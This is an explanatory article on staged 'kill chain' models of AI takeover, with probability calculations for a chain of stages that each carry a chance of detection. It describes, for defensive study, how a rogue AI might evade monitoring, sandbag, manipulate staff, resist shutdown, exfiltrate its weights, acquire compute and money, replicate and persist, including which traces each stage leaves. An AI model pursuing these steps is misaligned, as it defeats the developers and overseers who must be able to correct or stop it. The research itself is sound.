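# Staged models of AI takeover with detection at each stage

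## What does it mean to describe an AI takeover as a chain of stages?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system gains so much power that people can no longer correct it or switch it off. A staged model divides the takeover into steps that the system would have to complete in order, such as evading its developer's monitoring, copying itself to outside computers and getting money. At each step, the system has some chance of failing and some chance of being detected. The method comes from military planning by way of computer security, where it is usually called a kill chain. A kill chain describes an attack as a series of stages, each of which the defender may be able to stop.

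### What a rogue AI starts with

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. An agent is a model running in a software loop with access to tools such as a command line or an email account. It can act, read the result and act again until it finishes a task. A rogue AI is one that acts against the intentions of its developer and its operator. The underlying fault is called misalignment, which *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) defines as a model's goals, and therefore its actions, deviating from what its developers or deployers intended.

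At first, such a system owns nothing and runs on a company's machines, where staff can read its logs, withdraw its permissions and end the process. Exfiltration, which means copying weights or data to a place outside the owner's control, would remove some of that dependence, but the copied weights do nothing until someone or something runs them. That takes specialised chips, which the system would have to pay for or steal the use of. Even if it then achieved autonomous replication, setting up working copies of itself on other machines without human help, it would still be running on other people's servers, far from having power over a society that can cut the electricity. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might spot a loss of control from public information, describes an agent that escapes its developer and goes on to accumulate compute, labour, finance, energy and physical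 infrastructure. A takeover is described as a chain because much of this depends on having something else first.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, present the standard argument for why an AI system would gather resources. Resources, continued operation and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to pursue them whatever its final goal. Uuk and colleagues distinguish this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people hand over one decision after another until nobody can oversee the result. A chain of stages suits the active kind, but passive loss of control involves no attack to interrupt, which is one reason to criticise the chain model as a whole.

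Active loss of control on the scale of a takeover remains a forecast. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They gave autonomous replication the lower grade "speculative" because the two studies of it had conflicting results. The grades measure the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. They cover systems only up to mid-2025, an older generation than the one now in use.

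### From air strikes to computer intrusions

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moved on the Earth's surface. The phrase became an unofficial slogan and later grew to include "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The six words describe an attack from the attacker's side: locating the target, establishing its exact position, following it, choosing the weapon and the aircraft, striking, and checking the damage.

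By 2003, when the same magazine published *Compressing the Kill Chain*, the Air Force was calling this cycle the kill chain and trying to complete it in under ten minutes. It had in mind the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft had excellent weapons and destroyed fixed targets with great success. But they could not hit Iraq's mobile missile launchers before they fired, because locating a launcher took longer than its crew needed to shoot and drive away.

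*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper by three analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, describes how to break an opponent's chain, whereas the Air Force wanted to speed up its own. The opponents were advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal military, commercial or government secrets. Defenders conventionally responded after a break-in by looking for the flaw that had let the intruder in. Hutchins and colleagues proposed studying the whole intrusion from the intruder's point of view and divided it into seven phases. The table sets each phase beside an email that Lockheed Martin's incident team intercepted on 3 March 2009.

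| Phase | What the intruder does | The email of 3 March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Selects targets and learns about them | Five recipients, all of whom had received similar emails before; a genuine form from the website of an aerospace institute |
| Weaponization | Combines malicious code with a deliverable file | A PDF that contained the form and a hidden installer |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target | A message in the name of someone who really worked at the institute |
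| Exploitation | Triggers the code through a software flaw or a user's mistake | A flaw in Adobe's PDF software, public since 19 February and without a patch until 10 March |
| Installation | Places a lasting backdoor on the computer | A backdoor that opening the PDF would have installed |
| Command and control | Connects the computer to a server from which the intruder can operate it | A server that the backdoor would have contacted through ordinary web requests |
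| Actions on objectives | Steals data, does damage or moves on to other machines | Nothing: the defenders had already stopped the intrusion |

The paper's central claim is that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary", because the phases depend on one another. The backdoor cannot report to its server unless the installation worked, the installation needs the exploit, and the exploit needs the email to arrive. An intruder therefore has to succeed at all seven phases, while the defender has to stop only one. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that, contrary to what they called conventional wisdom, such aggressors have no inherent advantage. The argument depends on every phase being necessary. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*, the company's current page on the method, still presents the model as a list of what adversaries "must complete" to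 reach their objective.

The rest of the 2009 case shows a second benefit, which is that defenders can use what they learn from one attempt to stop the next. A day after the first email, another arrived with a new subject and attachment but the same sender's address and backdoor, so the team could block it. A third email, on 23 March, had a different sender and different recipients. It exploited a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about, so no patch could have helped. The defenders still caught it because the intruders had reused the backdoor and an internet address from the second email. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that persistence becomes a liability, because each attempt gives the defender more to recognise, and an attacker who hopes to escape notice has to change every phase at once.

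As evidence this is thin. It is one company's account of three intrusions that its own team stopped, and it cannot show how often an intruder who did change everything got through unseen. The same adversary was also back within a day of the first failure. Breaking one link ends one run through the chain, and whether it is enough against an opponent who keeps returning is a separate matter. Two words help to keep this straight. An attempt is one try at a single stage. A campaign is one run through the chain from the first stage, so the emails of March 2009 make up three campaigns. (Hutchins and colleagues use "campaign" more broadly, for a series of linked intrusions that may stretch over years.)

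Security teams also needed more detail than seven phases could give. In 2013, MITRE, a US not-for-profit corporation, began a catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK, at first to record how advanced persistent threats behaved inside Windows networks. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains as the "why" and the "how". A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique is a way of reaching it.

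The tactics have no fixed order and an intrusion may skip some of them, whereas the kill chain consists of ordered phases. This difference matters when calculating risk. A catalogue of observed behaviour helps an analyst avoid overlooking something, but it gives no reason to think that blocking one tactic stops the attacker. To conclude that, the analyst has to show that the attacker cannot succeed without that tactic.

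### Three different "AI kill chains"

People now use the phrase "AI kill chain" for at least three situations. They differ in who is attacking whom.

In one kind of staged model, a human attacks an AI product. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides such an attack into recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. For example, the attacker might plant text in a public forum. A company's AI assistant later reads the text, wrongly treats it as an instruction, and leaks documents. The AI system is the victim, or at most an unwitting tool. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a separate catalogue of threats to AI systems, deals with the same kind of problem.

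In another, a human attacks an ordinary target with an AI system's help. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the AI developer Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what the account holders did with its Claude models to ATT&CK. Together, the accounts covered all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. Most used Claude for preparation, such as writing malware, and only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

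The most dangerous actor in the set, a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out one stage after another by itself. People still set the strategy and directed the final extraction of data. Guru and colleagues call this arrangement "human intent, AI execution".

In the remaining situation, the one that concerns a takeover, the AI system itself is the attacker and no human supplies the intent. Much of Lockheed Martin's chain is about getting in, but a rogue AI in its developer's data centre is already inside, with permissions that someone gave it for its work. Its difficulty is getting out and then staying out. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* compares such an AI to a disloyal employee, because US security policy defines insider risk by the misuse of authorised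 access.

Cases of humans attacking with AI's help still supply useful methods and data for studying AI takeover. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for instance, assigns a probability of success to each phase of several kinds of AI-assisted attack and multiplies the probabilities along the chain. The same arithmetic works when no human is involved. The data have to be used more carefully, because records of banned accounts show which stages people ask a model to help with, but not how often the model would succeed without an operator to choose the target, pay the bills and restart it when it gets stuck.

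Researchers have begun to publish staged models in which the AI is the attacker. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Google DeepMind has extended the ATT&CK approach to misaligned AI in a taxonomy of rogue AI tactics. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) draws on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It treats such an event as a chain of five links: reward hacking (scoring well on a task by means its designers did not intend), escape from containment, usable access, persistence and a failure of detection. The risk is the product of the five probabilities, each conditional on the links before it, so detection enters the calculation only once. A model with detection at each stage gives every link its own probability of discovery, which lets an analyst distinguish an alarm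 raised before the AI's weights leave the developer's systems from one raised a month afterwards.

A chain describes events that happen one after another, with time between them in which somebody may notice. A framework can multiply risk factors without describing a chain. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores AI models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplies the three scores, on the reasoning that risk is high only where all three coincide. These factors describe a system at one moment rather than a sequence of events. Across 13 models, the product correlated strongly (0.84) with how often each one completed a harmful objective unnoticed in 400 simulated cases, but some of that agreement is due to the design, because the team built the cases from the same traits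 it had scored.

### Preventing, detecting and responding

"Stopping" a stage can mean several things. Hutchins and colleagues sorted defensive measures under six verbs from US military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. In the exploitation phase, for example, monitoring software detects the malicious code, a patch denies it by removing the flaw it needs, and a protection built into the computer's memory disrupts it once it starts.

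Defences against a rogue AI can be divided more coarsely, into prevention, detection and response. Prevention, or hardening, makes a stage less likely to succeed. For example, a cap on how much data can leave a data centre hardens it against exfiltration, because model weights are large and copying them out would take a long time. Detection makes it more likely that somebody notices, as when an unusual outgoing transfer sets off an alarm. Response is whatever people do next, such as cutting the connection, cancelling the system's passwords, shutting it down, and working out what else it did.

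Detection achieves very little unless someone responds. A log entry that nobody reads gives no protection, and one that an engineer reads three weeks later may give hardly more. This is why detection lag matters, meaning the time between an unauthorised action and its discovery by someone able to respond. One sort of measure can also help another. The cap on outgoing data slows the copying, which gives someone time to respond to the alarm.

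Hardening can stop an agent's attempt, but if nobody notices the attempt, the agent can try again or look for another way in. This is a silent failure. If someone does notice, the developer can end the campaign and learn from it, much as Lockheed Martin's team used the email of 3 March to block the one of 4 March. How useful a response is also depends on the stage. A developer can switch off a system that is still on the developer's machines, but once a copy is running elsewhere, the developer has to find those machines and get help from whoever owns them.

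A developer with a limited budget cannot put every measure at every stage, so it needs to know where adding one more would most reduce the chance of a takeover. It also needs to know what a rogue AI would still have after a failed or detected attempt, such as a hidden copy, a funded account or some knowledge of where the alarms are, and how much easier that would make the next campaign.

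## Which stages would a rogue AI have to pass?

There is no standard list of stages. The most detailed list is *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, which a cybersecurity practitioner posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Other researchers have drawn up shorter lists for purposes such as testing models or working out what an outsider could detect. The lists include largely the same steps that a rogue AI would have to take to survive on machines its developer does not control, but in different orders. They barely cover how survival would turn into power.

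### The Loss of Control Threat Matrix

The matrix takes its division into tactics and techniques from MITRE ATT&CK. It treats the rogue AI as an insider already working in the system, so the first tactic is discovery, in which the agent learns what it is, what it is allowed to do and who is watching. In defence evasion, it gets past logs, automated monitors and human reviewers. In resource acquisition, it gains money, computing power, information and human help. Exfiltration moves weights or data beyond the operator's control, replication sets up working copies on new machines, and persistence keeps those copies running when people try to remove them.

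The author assumes an agent that is both misaligned and very capable, but leaves open what permissions it has and how good the developer's security is. Whether the agent can use a technique therefore depends on its access. An agent without a command line, for instance, cannot use one to explore. Leaving these conditions open makes the matrix widely applicable, but no technique has a single probability of success, since stealing weights might be easy at one company and hopeless at another.

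The author instead rates each technique by how much of it AI agents have already carried out. "Full" means that agents have completed it from end to end, and "partial" means that they have done some of it. "Theoretical" techniques come from the research literature, and "proposed" ones are the author's own suggestions.

| Tactic | Full | Partial | Theoretical or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Exploring the system through a command line; finding passwords and keys | Working out its own situation; listing its tools and permissions | None |
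| Defence evasion | None | Evading oversight; manipulating people; sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests); escaping containment | None |
| Resource acquisition | Collecting an organisation's internal information | Obtaining funds; recruiting human help; hijacking computers | None |
| Exfiltration | Taking an organisation's data | Taking the model's own weights | None |
| Replication | None | Running a copy on new machines; spreading to further machines; deploying smaller subagents | Theoretical: copies that go on to make copies by themselves |
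| Persistence | None | Resisting shutdown; controlling a network of hijacked machines | Theoretical: improving its own capabilities. Proposed: dormant backup copies; adapting to unfamiliar hardware; dividing into separate cells; using decoys against the people trying to remove it |

Of the 25 techniques, four are rated full, 15 partial, two theoretical and four proposed. The ratings get weaker towards the end of the chain, and all four of the author's own suggestions concern persistence.

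The rating "partial" covers a wide range. Recruiting human help is rated "partial" because a model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit in an early test reported in 2023. Obtaining funds is rated "partial" because agents can open cryptocurrency wallets and write fraudulent emails, although they kept failing the identity checks that financial firms require. An agent that fails an identity check has not obtained any funds, so a stage rated "partial" may be one that no agent has ever passed.

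The "full" ratings also need care because all four are based on the same 2025 Anthropic report, which describes an espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Claude. The case is good evidence that a model can do these things, but much weaker evidence that a model would do them on its own initiative, because people supplied the intent. The author similarly warns that most of the evidence in the matrix comes from controlled tests, often with an agent that researchers had told to do exactly what they were measuring.

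The author acknowledges that the ratings also rest on old evaluations, many of them at least a year old, and that current models are probably well ahead of them. Some entries already look out of date. The entry on containment finds no evidence that agents can defeat complex setups with layered defences, but the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 casts doubt on that. The entry on spreading to further machines relies on two papers from 2024 and describes agents that struggle to run even basic self-spreading programs, but a paper from May 2026 is titled *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The matrix is therefore more useful as a checklist of what a defender should look for than as a record of what AI can do today.

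### Other accounts of the same journey

The matrix's end point, autonomous replication and adaptation, is an older idea. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced it as a category of evaluation in 2023. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes a scenario in which AI agents that nobody controls obtain money and computing power, multiply, and evade attempts to shut them down. Past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as a capability that would require safeguards, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

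The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned much the same sequence into a set of tests called RepliBench. Its four areas are obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats obtaining compute and money as the early stages and replication and persistence as the later ones, and models do better on the early ones. RepliBench has no separate area for discovery or for evading the developer's monitoring, so it covers the middle and end of the matrix but leaves out the part that takes place under that monitoring.

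A different approach is to grade the stages instead of ordering them. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for self-replication, defines one scale for replication and another for persistence, each from 0 to 5. On the replication scale, level 0 is copying a file within a folder, level 3 is moving to a remote machine and level 4 is spreading across a network. The persistence scale runs from a copy that stops when its parent program ends to one embedded in the computer's hardware. A high level on one scale does not imply a high level on the other. This usefully corrects the lists, because a single "replication" stage combines a trivial act with an extremely difficult one.

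*Signals in the Noise* presents its power-seeking threat model largely as a story. An agent inside an AI company learns that an upcoming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. Over several weeks, it obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to an outside cloud. By the time researchers notice the unusual compute use and try to isolate the system, several external copies are already running. The copies then pay for more compute from cryptocurrency accounts that the agent funded with rewards for reporting software flaws.

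The study's team set this out with the Diamond Model, a method from security intelligence that describes an attacker by its identity, capabilities, infrastructure and victims. The profile includes two features missing from the matrix. The first is a feedback loop in which more compute makes the agent more capable, which helps it get more compute. The second is that the agent has no chosen victim. It takes resources where it finds them, so an analyst cannot predict its next move by asking whom it wants to hurt. The team believes current systems have not fully demonstrated this scenario, but expects that to change quickly.

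Some well-known lists are unordered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a table of capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, oversight evasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. The eight properties that Uuk and colleagues assessed are also unordered, and the researchers did not try to model how the properties combine. Such lists help a company decide what to test but, like ATT&CK, they do not show which failure would stop an attack.

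### The missing last step

Persistence is the last tactic in the matrix and the last area of RepliBench. An AI system that has got that far is hard to remove, but it does not govern anything. To take over, it would still have to gain power over people, through politics, the economy, weapons or some other means, and the lists do not cover this step.

The term "power-seeking" partly hides the gap because it sounds as if it covers the last step. Uuk and colleagues use it for a general tendency to gather resources and resist interference, and explicitly do not mean political or economic power. The agent in *Signals in the Noise* gathers more than most, including energy and physical infrastructure, but the scenario ends with the outside copies and their funding. The paper mentions wider harm only conditionally, "if resource accumulation enables subsequent harmful actions", and does not specify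 those actions.

The lists do include influence over people, but only as a means to earlier stages. In the matrix, manipulating people is a way of evading defences, and recruiting them is a way of acquiring resources. Huang and colleagues count persuasion as a way of evading monitoring. None of these entries covers an AI system that gives orders to an army, or one that a government depends on too much to switch off.

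At the other end, writers on catastrophic risk describe the outcome without the steps. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define existential risks as those from which humanity could never recover its full potential, and include scenarios in which advanced systems permanently disempower people. A copy running on a rented server is still very far from permanently disempowering humanity, and there may be several further stages in between, each with its own chances of failure and detection. An estimate that stops at persistence is an estimate of escape, and anyone who reads it as the probability of a takeover is assuming that the AI is certain to pass every later stage.

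A research programme has sensible reasons to leave the step out, though they don't affect how likely the step is. Researchers can test in a sealed environment whether a model sets up a copy of itself, but nobody can run a comparable test of whether it could take over a country. Defenders also have good reason to focus on the stages where they can still act.

### Needs, traces and observers

Each stage requires something from the outside world and tends to leave a trace there. The table below combines the infrastructure requirements and traces from *Signals in the Noise* with the countermeasures from *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*. The last row is the most speculative, for the reasons just given.

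| Stage | What it needs | What trace it leaves | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading monitoring | Knowledge of what the operator records and checks; a plausible explanation for its actions | Probing of settings and permissions; a mismatch between what the agent reports and what the logs contain | The developer, or the company using the agent; the public only if users share transcripts |
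| Exfiltration | Access to the weights, a connection to the outside and somewhere to store the file | A very large outgoing transfer; credentials in use from an unusual place | The developer; the cloud provider that receives the file, if it looks |
| Compute | Money, stolen credentials or poorly protected machines; for a frontier model, at least eight to 16 specialised chips | Unexplained chip use; odd bills; new accounts with heavy demand | The cloud provider; the owner of a hijacked machine; the developer, while the agent still uses internal machines |
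| Money | Something to sell or steal, and an account or wallet to hold the proceeds | Failed identity checks; fraud reports; unusual payments or cryptocurrency transfers | Banks and payment firms; government, through fraud investigations; the public, for transfers on an open blockchain |
| Replication | Weights, compute and software to run the model | Unauthorised programs serving a model; network traffic that resembles a swarm of bots | The cloud provider; independent researchers, in part, through public records of internet addresses and hosting |
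| Influence | People or institutions that act on what the system tells them, pays them for or controls | Complaints and shared conversations; purchasing or budgets that drift from stated policy | The public and journalists; government; the affected institution; banks, where money changes hands |

Who is best placed to detect a rogue AI changes from stage to stage. At first the developer can see nearly everything, while outsiders can see almost nothing. Once the weights have left the developer's systems, the developer can see little, and cloud providers and banks hold the useful records. They are mostly looking for fraud and unpaid bills, so an AI system that pays its bills gives them little cause to investigate. The matrix's author concluded from this that developers should set up joint procedures with cloud providers before they need them. *Signals in the Noise* found no institution that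 currently combines these kinds of evidence to look for loss of control.

Leaving a trace also doesn't guarantee detection, and the 14 specialists interviewed for the study disagreed about how much anyone would notice. A cybersecurity director called monitoring traffic to the addresses of AI providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The reasoning is that few companies can run frontier models, so an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of those companies at every step of its thinking. A software engineer thought it futile to look for technical differences between agents and people, because both increasingly use the same devices and channels. A security engineer recalled years of attempts to flag abnormal behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that".

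The director's strategy also becomes weaker after exfiltration, because it relies on the agent using a commercial provider's model. A rogue AI that runs its own stolen weights need not contact a provider, and the study estimates that a fully self-hosted agent leaves almost no external traces. Its hardware is then the better clue, since it needs eight to 16 specialised chips in somebody's data centre. The strategy therefore works better before a successful escape than after it, when outside detection would matter most.

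Money may be less of an obstacle than its place in the lists implies. The same study estimates that a very active agent could produce five million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day for about $75 through a commercial provider. That is roughly $27,000 a year, which is less than many salaries and would hardly stand out in a bank's records. However, this is the price of renting access to a model, and an agent running its own weights would have to pay for the chips.

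### Which stages depend on which

The lists order the stages differently. In the matrix, resource acquisition comes before exfiltration, and AISI also counts compute and money as early stages. In the power-seeking scenario, the agent copies its weights before it earns money. These orders are compatible because only some stages depend on others.

Replication has the firmest dependency, since it requires both the weights and a machine powerful enough to run them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes this as an additional barrier for a rogue frontier system, which would have to exfiltrate or recreate its weights and might need specialised infrastructure to run them. A model whose weights are already public would not need to exfiltrate them, but it would still need the hardware.

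Exfiltration and the search for compute do not depend on each other, so an agent can pursue both at once. It needs somewhere to store the model's weights, but storage is a much smaller demand than the chips to run the model. Working in parallel saves time but leaves two sets of traces in the same period, and a developer who discovers one has a reason to look for the other.

A rogue AI can buy compute, or it can hijack machines and avoid paying, at least until their owners notice. Over a longer period, getting compute depends more on having money. Raizada and colleagues observe that many of the riskier forms of persistence require an agent to acquire compute, and therefore the money to buy it. They left this out of their tests because financial access was too complex to simulate. They also describe a trade-off that applies to every stage: actions that do more to keep an agent running are harder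 and more likely to attract attention.

Two items on the lists, evading monitoring and gaining influence, are hardly stages in the sense of steps that a rogue AI completes and leaves behind. Evading monitoring has to continue for as long as anyone is watching, and the watchers change, from the developer's staff to a cloud provider's fraud team and perhaps to the police. It is better seen as part of every other stage, where it lowers the chance of detection. Influence can also begin at any time. An agent might persuade an engineer to grant it a permission long before it has a copy outside, and the matrix's entry on manipulation is deliberately broad because it bears on several tactics.

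Estimating the probability of the whole chain depends on distinguishing requirements from alternatives. The agent needs both weights and compute, so failing to get either one stops replication. But it can buy compute or steal it, so a defence that blocks purchases still leaves theft. Multiplying the probabilities of all the listed stages treats every stage as a requirement, so the product will be too low if some are alternatives.

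## How is the chance of completing the chain calculated?

In a simple example, a rogue AI must complete five stages. At every stage, each attempt has a success probability p of 0.6, leaving detection aside, and a detection probability d of 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real takeover, but they show how much the result depends on whether the AI can retry. If it gets one attempt at each stage, it completes the chain undetected about 2.5% of the time. If it can retry after every undetected failure, the figure is about 17.5%.

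### One attempt at each stage

To move on, the AI needs an attempt that works and that nobody notices. If the chance of detection is the same whether or not the attempt works, the chance of both is

s = p(1 − d) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

The AI needs this result five times in a row, which has a probability of 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%.

The other 52% of attempts include 20% that somebody notices and stops and 32% that are silent failures, meaning they fail without anyone noticing. The probability of a silent failure is (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.4 × 0.8. Over the whole chain, detection ends about 37% of campaigns, and silent failures end about 60%. Under the one-attempt rule, most campaigns therefore end without anyone stopping the AI. The rule may be right for a stage that offers a single opportunity, such as a password that expires within the hour, but at other stages the AI can try again.

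Success and detection may also not be independent, because a clumsy attempt is more likely both to fail and to set off an alarm. In the extreme case, every detected attempt would have failed anyway. Then s is 0.6 instead of 0.48, and the chance of completing five stages rises from 2.5% to 7.8%, even though p and d are the same.

### Repeated attempts

Now let the AI repeat a stage after each silent failure, as often as it likes, and let detection end the campaign. (That is a simplification, since a copy or a funded account may survive detection.) Write F for the chance that the AI eventually passes the stage. With probability s it passes on the first attempt. With probability 1 − s − d it fails silently, and it then faces the same stage with the same chance F as before. So

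F = s + (1 − s − d)F

and solving for F gives

F = s/(s + d)

In the example this is 0.48/0.68, or about 71%. Raising the unrounded figure to the fifth power gives about 17.5%. The AI can fail only by being detected, so detection ends all the other campaigns.

A few retries give the AI most of this benefit. If r is the chance of a silent failure, the chance of passing a stage within n attempts is F(1 − rⁿ). Allowing two attempts per stage raises the chance of completing all five stages from 2.5% to 10%, and allowing three raises it to 15%.

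With unlimited attempts, only the ratio of s to d affects the result. At a much harder stage, with p = 0.05 and d = 0.02, the AI would pass on a single attempt about 5% of the time, compared with 48% at the original stage. But with unlimited attempts its chance is 0.049/0.069, again about 71%, because it fails far more often but each attempt carries a much lower risk of detection. If d is zero, the AI will eventually pass any stage where it has a nonzero chance of success.

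Difficulty still matters in two situations. The first is when time or money limits the number of attempts. With three attempts, the AI would pass the harder stage only 14% of the time, against 68% for the easier one. The second is when making a stage harder leaves each attempt as noticeable as before, because the AI then has to risk detection more often. Halving p from 0.6 to 0.3 while d stays at 0.2 lowers the chance of passing from 71% to 55%.

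The formula with repeated attempts also depends on what p means. If p = 0.6 means that each attempt has a separate 60% chance of working, trying again helps. But an analyst who gives a stage a probability of 0.6 may mean that the model is 60% likely to be capable of it. A model that lacks the ability will keep failing until somebody notices, so the chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, the same as with one attempt. Expert estimates can easily mix the two meanings, although the chance of completing the chain is 17.5% under the first and 2.5% under the second.

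Security researchers have applied the same reasoning to ordinary intrusions. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (Outkin, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) models an attack that starts with a phishing email and ends with access to the control units of a power grid. Each hour, the attacker advances, stays at the same step, or is detected and has to start again. While the malicious program waits for a route to an engineer's workstation, for example, the hourly chances of these outcomes are 47%, 28% and 25%. The formula gives 0.47/(0.47 + 0.25), or a 65% chance of getting past that step undetected.

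Multiplying the hourly chances of advancing at each step of the route gives about 2%. Allowing for the hours the attacker spends waiting raises this to 3.9%, in line with the figure of about 4% that Outkin and colleagues report for an attack that succeeds undetected. Their inputs are rough, since they came from published research and expert opinion. In their model, detection sends the attacker back to the start but doesn't end the campaign, so an attacker who persists is very likely to succeed eventually.

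### Detection that builds up with time

A rogue AI's risk of being detected grows over time, even when it attempts nothing new. For example, an auditor could come across a hidden copy on a rented server. If the chance of discovery is 2% a day, the chance that nobody has found the copy after t days is 0.98ᵗ, which is about 55% after 30 days and 16% after 90.

For a stage that takes a fixed time, the chance of success is multiplied by the chance of remaining unnoticed throughout. Suppose copying the weights out over a restricted connection takes 30 days, and a tighter restriction doubles this to 60. The chance of remaining unnoticed then falls from 55% to 30%, even though the alarms are no better.

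When the time a stage takes is uncertain, the formula s/(s + d) still works if s and d are chances per day instead of per attempt. A 5% daily chance of success and a 2% daily chance of detection give a 71% chance of completing the stage, the same as for the harder stage above. The AI would spend an average of about two weeks in the stage before moving on or getting caught.

A constant daily chance is convenient but not very realistic, because defenders learn. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) describes an intrusion with two counters, one for the attacker's progress and one for the attacker's moves that the defender has observed. Even a failed move can add to the second counter. The higher that count, the more likely the defender is to recognise and halt the next move.

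The attacker's chance of completing the chain depends on how quickly the defender gets better at detecting moves. If the chance of detecting a move levels off below certainty, a longer chain delays the attacker but doesn't keep the attacker out. If the chance of missing a move instead shrinks at least as fast as one over the square of the number of moves observed, the attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as the chain gets longer. These results apply to long chains, so they don't give a probability for a chain of five stages. They also assume that the defender keeps and uses the evidence from failed moves. Detection could instead become less likely over time, for instance if a rogue AI learned where the alarms were.

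### Alternative routes through a stage

Suppose that the AI has a 40% chance of buying the compute it needs and a 30% chance of hijacking it. It fails only if both routes fail, so its chance of getting compute is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses this formula for a human attacker's first access to a network, which may come through phishing or a software flaw. The paper also uses it for biological weapons, where there are several ways to acquire an agent and several ways to deliver it.

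The calculation changes when detection on one route also closes the other. Suppose two routes each have the original p of 0.6 and d of 0.2, so that s is 0.48 for both. The formula gives 73%, which is correct only if the AI can still use one route after it is caught on the other. If detection ends the campaign, the AI can try the second route only if it fails on the first without being detected, and its chance is 0.48 + 0.32 × 0.48, or 63%. Trying both at once lowers the chance to 54%, because the AI risks detection twice even when one route would have been enough.

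The routes also have to fail independently. If the AI plans to buy compute from either of two cloud providers with money from the same account, freezing the account closes both routes.

### When is it valid to multiply?

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened. This rule always holds, and it extends to any number of stages. The figure for each stage must therefore be the chance that the AI passes it given that it has already passed the earlier ones. An estimate for a stage in isolation, averaged over all the models and situations the analyst has in mind, may be very different.

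Suppose a developer doesn't know how capable its new model is. The model is equally likely to be very capable and pass each stage 90% of the time, or to be weaker and pass each stage 30% of the time. (This example ignores detection.) The average for each stage is 60%, and multiplying the averages for two stages gives 36%. But the very capable model passes both stages 81% of the time and the weaker one 9%, so the true chance is the average of those two figures, 45%.

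The product of the averages is too low because passing the first stage is evidence about the model. A model that has passed is probably the capable kind, so its chance at the second stage is 75%, not 60%, and its chance of passing both is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. The gap grows with the number of stages. For five stages, the averages give 8%, but the true figure is 30%. With a 20% chance of detection at each stage and one attempt, the averages give 2.5% and the true figure is 9.7%. Unlimited attempts largely remove the gap, because a weak model that nobody catches eventually passes every stage. The chance of completing the chain is then about 17%.

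Multiplying the average chances can be even further off when a monitor might be broken. If a monitor catches 90% of attempts when it works, but has a 10% chance of being out of order for the whole campaign, the average chance of getting past it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 19%. Squaring that for two stages gives 3.6%, but the true chance of passing both unnoticed is 10.9%, nearly all of it from the case in which the monitor is broken. For five stages, the averages give 0.025%, but the true chance is still 10%, so adding more stages under the same monitor hardly reduces it.

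Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, discusses it for the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, where a small shared cause can account for most of the chance that two barriers fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the extreme case for AI safety with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they always failed under the same conditions. Their review of seven alignment techniques tentatively found that the techniques share many failure modes.

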